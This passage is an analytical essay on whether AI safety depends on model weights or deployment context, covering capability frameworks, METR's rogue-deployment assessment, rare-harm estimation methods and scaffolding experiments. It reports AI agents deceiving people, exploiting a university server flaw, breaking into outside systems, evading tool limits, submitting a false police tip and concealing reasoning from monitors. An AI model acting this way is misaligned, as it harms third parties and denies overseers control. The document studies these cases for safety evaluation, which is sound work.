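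The framework also gives a better answer to Shah's question about when deployment begins. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the line between training and deployment matters for risk only because it roughly tracks the affordances a system has. A chatbot that learns from live conversations with the public already has many affordances, whatever its developer calls that stage. One of the paper's main recommendations is a new assessment whenever someone proposes to give a system more affordances. An inspector who followed it would not need to determine when deployment starts.

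### How much of this is in the weights

Sharkey and colleagues define absolute capability as a property of the whole AI system, including the developer's standing instructions and any database the model consults. In their example, a model with no hacking skills is given the documentation for a hacking tool in its instructions. The system might then be able to use the tool, because language models can learn from text they have just read. The researchers conclude that a new prompt can change a system's absolute capabilities while the weights stay the same.

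If the manual is in the prompt, it adds to the system's absolute capabilities. But if the same manual is on a website that the model could visit, access to the website is an affordance, and the system was absolutely capable of using the tool all along. This distinction is awkward because the danger is much the same either way. Taken literally, "any hypothetical set of affordances" also includes any document that anybody could write, so a model that follows written instructions well would be absolutely capable of almost everything, and so would its competitors. To say anything informative, the inspector has to consider only affordances that someone might realistically supply, which requires knowing something about the world.

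The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a language model more narrowly, as its architecture and parameters, that is, the function these compute. The function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. Harding and Sharadin treat everything else as background conditions, including the program that splits text into tokens, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, the developer's instructions, the filters, and any outside program that runs the model's code.

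Harding and Sharadin admit that this boundary is largely a convention. On their test, it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation, and as part of the background if evaluators vary it. When somebody chains many calls to a model together in a complicated way, they think it may be better to call the result a new model. The choice of convention is harmless as long as the inspector says which one she follows. She goes wrong if she tests the dental practice's whole assistant, including its filter, and then reports the result as a fact about the weights, because the bank will read the report too.

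### What it means to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin also propose that, roughly, a model is able to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they assume that today's models are not agents. Their account closely resembles the view that capabilities are dispositions, since both concern what a model would do under stated conditions.

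A model's refusal to write malware is poor evidence that it can't, because it hasn't tried. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. It usually declined requests for harmful content but complied when users "jailbroke" it, meaning they got around its training to refuse.

Requiring that a model do a task "reliably" seems less suitable when the question is about danger. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a company's computers in only 2% of its attempts, which by ordinary standards means it can't do the task. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who runs it 50 times still has about a 64% chance of at least one success, and with 200 runs the chance is about 98%. He needs a way to tell which attempt worked, but that isn't hard for a break-in. The number of attempts is an affordance, since it depends on how much computing time he can buy and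 whether anyone notices him. An inspector should therefore give the success rate rather than report only that the model usually fails.

Any claim about ability also depends on the choice of test. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Someone has to decide which vases to show him and what counts as a correct answer. If the examiner uses Yuan dynasty vases, Kevin's score is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. The same is true of models, so Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to consider where people will use a model. If it will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain plenty of those. Even an evaluation of capability alone therefore improves when the evaluator knows something about the deployment.

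They are interested in general abilities, as in "Jian can hit a home run", and set aside specific ones, as in "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". Jian still has the general ability when somebody takes away his bat. This distinction is much like the one between absolute and contextual capability.

They also separate what a model can do from what people can do with it, and leave the second topic to another paper. A model may be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers can create it using the model. An inspector worried about misuse needs to know what the programmers can do. She can't determine this from the weights, because it depends on what the programmers already know and where they would get stuck without the model.

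Sharkey and colleagues point out that propensities are harder to establish than capabilities. One demonstration in any setting proves that a system can do something, but showing what it tends to do requires a representative sample from a great many possible settings. This advantage disappears when an evaluator wants to prove that a capability is absent, because behavioural tests can't conclusively show that a system is unable to do something.

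### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to put a division like this into practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how their staff used and monitored AI agents.

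METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. These categories correspond fairly well to the European Commission's capabilities, propensities and affordances. However, the Commission, like Sharkey and colleagues, uses "affordances" more broadly than METR uses "opportunity", because it counts a system's spread through the world as an affordance.

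METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to the report, the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going against a serious effort to shut it down.

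The evidence on means was mixed. Agents completed software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as though they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power, but an agent can do plenty of damage while only trying to complete a task.

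Opportunity may depend partly on the weights, because they can affect whether a safeguard works. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. METR thought that reading the models' reasoning was likely to work as a safeguard, because the most advanced models couldn't do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning in ordinary language. If a company replaced its model with one that could do the same work without writing out its reasoning, monitoring would become less effective even if the monitoring system stayed the same. The inspector therefore can't simply list the safeguards and leave that part of the job to somebody else.

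METR assessed companies instead of single models, and planned to repeat the assessment periodically. It considers this much more promising for risks from misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. That reasoning is sound for these risks, because an agent working inside a company is in use before any release, and what it can do without being caught depends on how the company monitors it.

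METR acknowledges limits to this result. Any company could have left unannounced before approving the use of its private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its finding about robustness is not a reliable description of agents in December 2026.

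### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a police site that collects information on unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, writing that it remembered someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the page described no suspect and that the model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

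The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, according to the company's account in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH). The police site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. On 28 September, Anthropic discovered what had happened. It told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

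The elements fall under the following factors:

| Element | Factor | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Using a web form and writing a believable statement | Capability | The weights |
| Inventing a sighting and sending it to a real police site | Propensity | The weights, under these instructions |
| Instructions that didn't mention forms | Influence on propensity | The AI system |
| A browser that could reach live websites | Affordance | The AI system |
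| A public form that accepts anonymous tips | Affordance | The surrounding world |
| Ten weeks in which nobody noticed | Weak oversight | Anthropic's procedures |
| The spam check on the tip | Limit on the effect | The surrounding world |

The spam check largely determined the consequences of the model's action. On a site without one, the model would have done the same thing, but its message might have wasted days of detectives' time or led them to pursue an innocent person.

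The propensity is the hardest entry to identify. From the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says its view may change. If its current reading is right, the propensity was something like carelessness about whether an exercise has real consequences. An inspector who described it as "tends to lie to the police" would test for the wrong thing.

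Clearer instructions might not have been enough. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. This looks more like a lack of capability than a bad propensity. A more capable model would probably have recognised the last page. Sharkey and colleagues are right that more capable systems generally need more auditing, but some accidents happen because a system isn't capable enough.

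In a contrasting case from the same investigation, Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, encountered an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in the university's software, used it to run commands on the server and completed the calculations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four types of behaviour, including this one, getting at data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on a web tool. According to Fortune, Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A weaker model may have the same propensity but fewer ways to act on it, and would have had to give up in the university case.

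Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. In response, it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, which removes an affordance. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is also removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools, and extending its alignment training to web search and computer use. These training changes are meant to alter the models' propensities.

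Cutting the connection works immediately and doesn't depend on understanding the model, but it protects people only from the internal evaluations. The same model is just as persistent in a customer's browser. Better training, if it works, would benefit everyone who uses the resulting model, but Anthropic has said that training alone may not be sufficient. The company also tested new blocking tools on the cases it had reported, and the tools stopped all of them. That is encouraging, but it was to be expected because those cases prompted the tools, and the next case may look different.

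A more serious group of incidents shows that an affordance can be present without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident while collecting material for METR.

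Before these tests, an inspector could have written "acceptable to run without internet access", and she might have been right. But her verdict would have protected nobody, because the model did have internet access and the people running the tests didn't know it. An inspector who limits her verdict to certain settings should therefore ask how anyone would find out that the setting had changed. She should also interpret evidence about propensity with care. If a model believes it is in a simulation, its willingness to break into a computer there is weaker evidence of what it would do to a computer it knows to be real.

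### Keeping a strong model inside the company

If release gives a model so many affordances, a company might try to make a dangerous model safe by not releasing it. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about this in November 2026. Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that employees considered some models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, the sources said that the systems had been difficult or at times impossible to control in tests, and that some models had concealed their reasoning. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says the debate also covered whether companies should keep future frontier models internal, and whether they should keep training new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't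 make it safe".

The spokesperson was right, but keeping a model internal does remove some of the conditions for harm. Strangers can't ask it for help with a crime. It doesn't have millions of users, or the tools and accounts that thousands of businesses would connect it to. This greatly reduces the risk of misuse such as phishing, provided nobody steals the weights.

Withholding a model from release does much less about a model that misbehaves on its own, because people inside the company still use it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but that staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. An internal coding agent may be able to change the company's own software, which no customer's copy could do. If the data it generates goes into training, it could also influence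 later models. In these respects, internal use can give a model more dangerous opportunities than release would.

Keeping a model internal also doesn't reliably keep it away from the outside world. One of the models in the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July was an internal research model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was testing its agents, they broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own security tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. The public played no part in any of these incidents. Test environments may even be riskier in one respect, because developers often switch off the usual safeguards to see what a model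 can do.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise favoured by some people at the companies, which is to offer advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Whether this would help depends on which factor is causing the worry. If it is a capability that criminals would exploit, limiting who may use the model and for what could remove most of the danger. If it is a propensity to deceive the people supervising it, letting a mathematician use the model is safer than letting it work on a company's training code, but the model would have the same propensity in both cases.

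## Defining safe so that the question has an answer

If a model is less likely to do harm when a mathematician uses it than when a company uses it in its training code, the probability of harm depends on both the model and the setting. Anyone who states that probability therefore has to say what they are holding fixed. Doing so resolves much of the dispute about whether safety is a property of the weights.

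### Three meanings of "safe"

The probability is:

P(H | w, c)

Here w stands for the model's weights and c for one deployment context, such as the dental practice with its filter, its receptionist and a year of patients' messages. H is a particular harm, such as a wrong dose that puts a patient in hospital. The expression is the probability that H happens if these weights run in that context. H should include only harm that the model contributes to, so that a wrong dose caused only by a misread label doesn't count against the model.

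The inspector needs two more things before she can call a model safe. One is the context class C, the set of contexts that she intends her verdict to cover. The other is a tolerance, written with the Greek letter ε (epsilon), which is the highest probability of harm that somebody has decided to accept. "Safe" could then mean any of the following:

- **Safe everywhere:** the largest value of P(H | w, c), over all the contexts c in C, is at most ε.
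- **Safe on average:** the average of P(H | w, c) over C is at most ε. To take an average, the inspector needs a distribution D, which gives each context a share D(c) according to how common it is, with the shares adding up to 1. The average is the sum of D(c) × P(H | w, c).
- **Safe somewhere:** P(H | w, c) is at most ε for at least one context c in C.

A model that is safe everywhere is also safe on average, and one that is safe on average is safe somewhere, because an average can't be lower than every number that went into it. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose 1,000 dental practices use the assistant and ε is 1%. In 990 of them, a good filter keeps the chance of a serious overdose at 0.1%. The other ten have no filter, and the chance there is 50%. The average is about 0.6%, so the model is safe on average, but it is not safe everywhere because the chance at those ten practices is far above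 1%.

Safety standards have long included a context class and a tolerance. NIST, the US standards agency, uses an international definition under which a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". *Safety aspects*, a guide for standards writers, sets a goal of "tolerable risk" for both the intended use of a product and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a self-driving car, engineers call the defined conditions the operational design domain, which according to McDermid and colleagues includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather.

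Including foreseeable misuse is useful for AI because it stops a developer from choosing a C that contains only polite customers. But somebody still has to decide what is reasonable. In the discussion of *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, the commenter who defended the unrated metal rod also pointed out that a rod that meets its standard is safe only if the standard is reasonable. He thought anyone who tried to define "reasonable" would have to either rely on common sense or formalise everything. The inspector can therefore state and defend C and ε, but she can't find them by studying the weights.

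### Leaving the contexts unlimited

If the inspector lets C include every context that anyone could build, hardly any capable model is safe in all of them, because somebody could always put it in charge of a power station with no human operators.

If "safe" means that no possible prompt produces harmful behaviour, training a model to refuse won't make it safe. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a particular mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, with a probability that grows with the length of the prompt. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves a context in which the behaviour is likely. The proof doesn't show that anyone will find or type that prompt, which is a good reason not to count every possible prompt when defining "safe".

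Even weak models fail if C is wide enough, because a saboteur could connect a floodgate to a spell-checker so that the gate opens at the first misspelt word.

Being safe somewhere is just as uninformative, because almost every model passes. Even the most dangerous model does nothing while its file sits unloaded on a disk. A customer learns almost nothing about a particular model from a test that almost every model fails or almost every model passes.

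"Safe on average" is an even worse definition, because an average can't be calculated without a distribution of contexts. No natural rule determines how much each possible context should count, and someone could get almost any answer by changing those proportions.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of distribution matters for a fairly mundane failure, in which a model responds to a short prompt with 20,000 tokens or more. They generated random 40-token prompts, using a language model's internal map of its vocabulary to set how likely each token was to appear. A nine-billion-parameter Nvidia model failed on about 55% of prompts when they used its own map, and on about 0.9% when they used the map from a small Qwen model. Neither number is the model's true failure rate, because, as Eshra and colleagues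 write, changing the distribution changes the quantity they are measuring rather than disturbing an underlying "intrinsic model-specific" rate.

Their prompts look nothing like real questions, and they warn readers not to treat the results as estimates of what happens in deployment. But the experiment also supports the other side, because the weights made a large difference when every model received prompts from the same distribution. The failure rate ranged from below 1% for some models to 100% for another.

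### Verdicts that hold across a whole class

If the inspector does limit C, she can give a verdict from the weights alone only when it would be the same for every context in C, with P(H | w, c) either at or below ε in all of them or above ε in all of them. If it is below ε for the dental practice and above ε for the bank, she could truthfully report that the model isn't safe everywhere in C, but a dentist who reads her report won't learn whether his own assistant is safe.

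Some verdicts hold in almost any setting, such as the verdict that a model is too weak to contribute to a harm. Even then, the inspector has to exclude cases like the floodgate, where all the danger comes from the surroundings.

The commenter on Manheim's essay who argued that only applications can be unsafe, not models, still made a claim of this form about GPT-4. He thought tests by ARC, an AI safety group, had shown that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that wasn't already dangerously capable without it. That conclusion applies to the model across a very broad context class. He called the result impressive for a new AI model but unimpressive by the standards of any other industry, since a carmaker would get no praise for showing that a car's entertainment system never takes control and drives the car off a cliff.

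*AI safety is not a model property* makes an exception for outputs that are harmful in themselves, and verdicts about these also come close. For sexual images of children, the harm H is the existence of the image. A model that readily produces such images fails wherever people can ask for them and receive them. That condition still limits C, but so weakly that an inspector loses little by leaving it unstated.

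### Ill-posed questions and hard ones

The question "How long is the drive to the airport?" is ill-posed, meaning that no answer can be correct, until someone says where the drive starts. If a patient asks how long the drive will take from the dental practice next Friday at five, there will be a correct answer, but the question is hard because nobody knows that answer yet.

"Is this model safe?" has no definite answer until someone specifies C, H and ε. Even then, the inspector may not be able to find the answer. The harm may be too rare to show up in any test she can run, or the relevant fact may be in the weights in a form that no practical method can extract. Some mathematical proofs suggest that this second problem will sometimes occur.

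An ill-posed question and a hard one need different remedies. Even perfect tools for inspecting neural networks wouldn't answer an ill-posed question, because someone still has to decide which contexts count. Making that decision doesn't make a hard question easy unless the inspector deliberately picks a narrower C that she can handle. An inspector who answers "unknown" should say which problem she has, since a customer can often fix an ill-posed question himself by describing what he plans to do.

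A safety question can be about the weights and about other things too, so it is too strong to say, as some people would, that all safety questions about bare weights are ill-posed. For example, "Would these weights, behind this filter, in these thousand dental practices, cause a serious overdose next year with a probability above 1%?" is a good question about the weights, as well as about the filter and the dental practices.

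### One file, three deployments

An example with invented numbers shows how far the verdict can move while the weights stay the same. Let H be a serious theft of private data, and let ε be 1% over the whole deployment. Suppose that each use of the model has the same small chance p of causing the theft, and that the uses are independent, meaning that what happens in one has no bearing on what happens in the others. One use then passes without harm with probability 1 − p, all n uses do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one theft is:

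1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Deployment of the same weights | Chance of harm per use (p) | Uses (n) | Chance of at least one harm | Result at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser with no internet connection | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 million | About 0.1% | Passes |
| Agent with internet access | 10⁻⁸ | 10 million | About 9.5% | Fails |
| Weights released for anyone to download | Unknown | Unknown | No number | No verdict |

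The summariser can do little harm except by writing a misleading summary, so its chance of harm per use is tiny. The agent can open accounts, run code and send files, and its chance of harm per task is a hundred times higher.

The number of uses matters as much as the tools, so a verdict that omits it is incomplete. The agent would pass in a trial of one million tasks, because its chance of causing a theft would be just under 1%. The summariser would fail if people used it somewhat more than 100 million times. This is a good reason to treat how widely a system is distributed as one of its affordances, as Sharkey and colleagues do.

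The downloadable weights get no number because nobody knows how many people will run them, with what tools, or after what changes. If the developer hasn't said which of these uses count, the question is ill-posed. The inspector could fix this by defining C as whatever people do with the weights over the next five years. The question would then have an answer, but she couldn't know it on the day of release. She could still say, for example, that the limit will be broken if people run the weights as agents like this one for much more than a million tasks.

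Whether the agent passes depends on the assumption that thefts are independent. Suppose they come in batches of ten, because a flaw that one customer runs into also hits nine others. The average chance per task is still 10⁻⁸, and the expected number of thefts over the deployment is still 0.1. But the chance of any theft at all falls from 9.5% to just under 1%, so the agent now passes, although on average just as many people lose their data. Under a tolerance for "at least one harm", ten harms that arrive together count the same as one. If the inspector cares about the size of a disaster, she has to include it in H.

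The summariser's result is more robust because, no matter how the uses depend on one another, the chance of at least one harm can't exceed n times the average chance per use, which here is 0.1%. The bound still requires the right value of p. If thieves learn from one success and tell others, later uses are more dangerous than early ones, and an average taken from the early ones will be too low.

There is evidence that failures do bunch together. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made about 100,000 versions of each of a set of simple school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's errors came when a particular fraction was 2/7. On other problems, two other models made 86% and 81% of their errors at a single value. The independence assumption can still hold if users come across the bad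 fraction separately and at random, but it fails when many of them send the same thing, for example because a popular app adds the same instructions to every request.

### Estimating harm too rare to test for

The inspector in the example knew p, but a real inspector has to estimate it, and simple testing is impractical when p is very small. Kim and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about ten million samples to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. By the same formula, measuring the agent's rate of 10⁻⁸ would take ten billion test tasks, a thousand times as many as in the deployment itself. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as too small to estimate by plain sampling.

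In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, found a way to get more information from a small test. A query the model refuses may still have some chance of working if the user sends it again, and they called this chance the query's elicitation probability. A test in which the model refuses everything can therefore still be informative, because some of the refused queries were more likely to work than others.

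Their method borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score increases, once the scores are high enough. Fit that line, which has the form log(fraction) = aψ + b.
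4. Extend the line. In a deployment with n queries, the worst one should be at about the score that only a fraction 1/n of queries exceed, so set the fraction to 1/n and solve for ψ. Converting ψ back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst query.

They could then forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful output when each is sent once:

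1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula from the example, except that each query now has its own probability.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

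These are good results for a difficult problem, but they aren't precise enough for a verdict like the one in the example. When the researchers forecast aggregate risk from 1,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20. An error of that size could turn the summariser's 0.1% into 2%, or the agent's 9.5% into about 0.5%, reversing either verdict.

Most of the forecasts also concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to measure but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

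Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to the inspector's problem, because it varied the deployment. They generated 100,000 sets of developer instructions, giving a model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

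In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the "deployment" was a sample from the same source as the test, at most about a thousand times larger. They did not study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. Their method forecasts behavior over a larger number of uses n, but only within the same context class C. If the inspector tested the model on patients' questions, she could use the method to forecast its behavior on a million more questions from patients, but not its behavior at the bank.

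### Later methods

Measuring elicitation probabilities by asking the same thing thousands of times takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that refuses less, and sampled answers from it. They then weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. For example, if the unsafe version was a thousand times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could measure a probability of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples.

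The same researchers showed why a single refusal is weak evidence. They put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request. Wording mattered even more. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but one of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the estimate to 19%. An inspector who describes her context class as "people asking about this topic" has therefore left out the wording, which can change the probability of a harmful answer by a factor of about 200,000.

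The method needs access to the weights, which an inspector in Filan's position would have. It also relies on a second AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and a capable enough misaligned model might cause harm that the judge doesn't recognise. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions to models that don't reason at length before they answer, so we don't yet know how accurate it is for agents on long tasks. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as "still in its infancy", which seems fair.

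OpenAI instead worked on the distribution D. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) started with real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often the replies showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these rates with the rates in real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Because the conversations were real, they also gave the new model fewer signs that it was being tested.

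When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So even with the right weights and nearly the right conversations, a small mismatch in the rest of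 the system could make a forecast badly wrong.

This method can still miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. If conversations are independent, the chance that it will is about 9.5%. They suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, much as Angell and colleagues do with answers.

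They also say that their forecasts hold only for the kind of traffic they sampled and are not evidence about a model that suddenly gains new affordances. A company that already runs a summariser could use its old conversations to forecast the common faults of the next one. It would have much less relevant traffic for its first agent with internet access, and none for weights that strangers will download.

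## Testing one model across different deployments

A company that already runs a summariser and wants to launch an agent would like to reuse as much of its earlier safety assessment as possible. It can run the same weights in both settings, change as little else as possible, and compare the rates of harm. Several groups ran experiments like this in 2026 and found that some of a model's properties stayed the same across settings, while others changed when the task changed.

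### Setting up a fair comparison

The experimenter keeps the weights w fixed and compares P(H | w, c₁) with P(H | w, c₂), where the two contexts differ in only one respect. If she changes the instructions and the tools together, she won't know which change caused any difference in the results.

Before seeing any results, she should also decide how large a difference would matter. Statisticians call this an equivalence margin, and drug regulators use one when a manufacturer wants to sell a generic drug. Without a margin, people tend to read "we found no significant difference" as "there is no difference", even though a small enough study will usually miss a real difference. To show that two settings are equivalent, the experimenter calculates a confidence interval, roughly the range of differences that fit her data, and checks that the whole interval lies inside the margin.

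Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, borrowed this approach from clinical trials and set a margin of two percentage points in either direction. He gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, questions about social bias, common misconceptions, which requests to refuse, and opinions that the user had already expressed. The last group tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The models answered directly and also through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and pass text between the calls:

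- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator.
- In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each separately and then combines the answers.

Across 60,112 scored answers, the results were:

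| How the model received the question | Answers scored safe | Change in points | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | 133 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | 14 |

The number needed to harm also comes from medicine, where it is the number of patients who would have to take a drug for one more to suffer a side effect. It is 1 divided by the change in risk. For map-reduce that is 1/0.073, or about 14, so one more answer counts as unsafe for every 14 questions put through the scaffold. "Harm" is a strong word here, since most of these answers were wrong choices on a multiple-choice test. The number also depends on the mix of questions. For map-reduce it was 5 on misconceptions and 12 on bias, and on refusals the scaffold improved the score by 8.4 points.

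ReAct and the critic both passed the equivalence test. ReAct's drop was also statistically significant, because Gringras had enough answers to detect a change too small to worry about. By contrast, his control test of facts about AI had only ten questions, each asked in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The scores for the two forms differed by one point, which was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from −16 to +15 points, so the result doesn't rule out a much larger difference.

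A margin of two percentage points is reasonable for common mistakes but far too wide for rare disasters. If a model never leaked private data in one deployment but leaked it in one of every hundred conversations in another, the difference would still fall within the margin. The agent in the previous section's example failed even though its chance of theft was only one in a hundred million per task. An inspector who reads that two deployments are "equivalent" should therefore compare the margin with the failure rate she can tolerate.

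### What an average can hide

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points. But Opus 4.6 fell from resisting the user's opinion 49.0% of the time to 32.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A customer who chose Opus over Llama for its 38-point lead when asked directly would have kept only 2.4 points of that lead in this scaffold.

Gringras looked for a reason in the smaller questions that the models wrote for themselves. When Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinion in these smaller questions, it resisted that opinion in 18.7% of cases, compared with 46.0% when it mentioned none of these. This correlation may not be causal, since the questions that led Opus to mention the user's politics may have been harder to begin with.

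The critic's small average effect also hides a large drop in accuracy on one type of bias question. Some of the questions come with a passage that contains the answer, while others come with a passage that doesn't, so the correct response is "unknown." The critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage lacked the answer but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained it. In a follow-up, Gringras found that the wording of the review instructions mattered more than the extra steps. He kept the number of calls the same and changed only how insistently the instructions warned about bias. The mildest instructions changed each model's accuracy by less than four points. The most insistent ones lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral Large 2, and the models said "unknown" more often even when the passage contained the answer.

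Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and question type were equivalent to asking directly. The margin should therefore apply to the model and harm the customer cares about, since an average over six models is no use to someone deploying only one.

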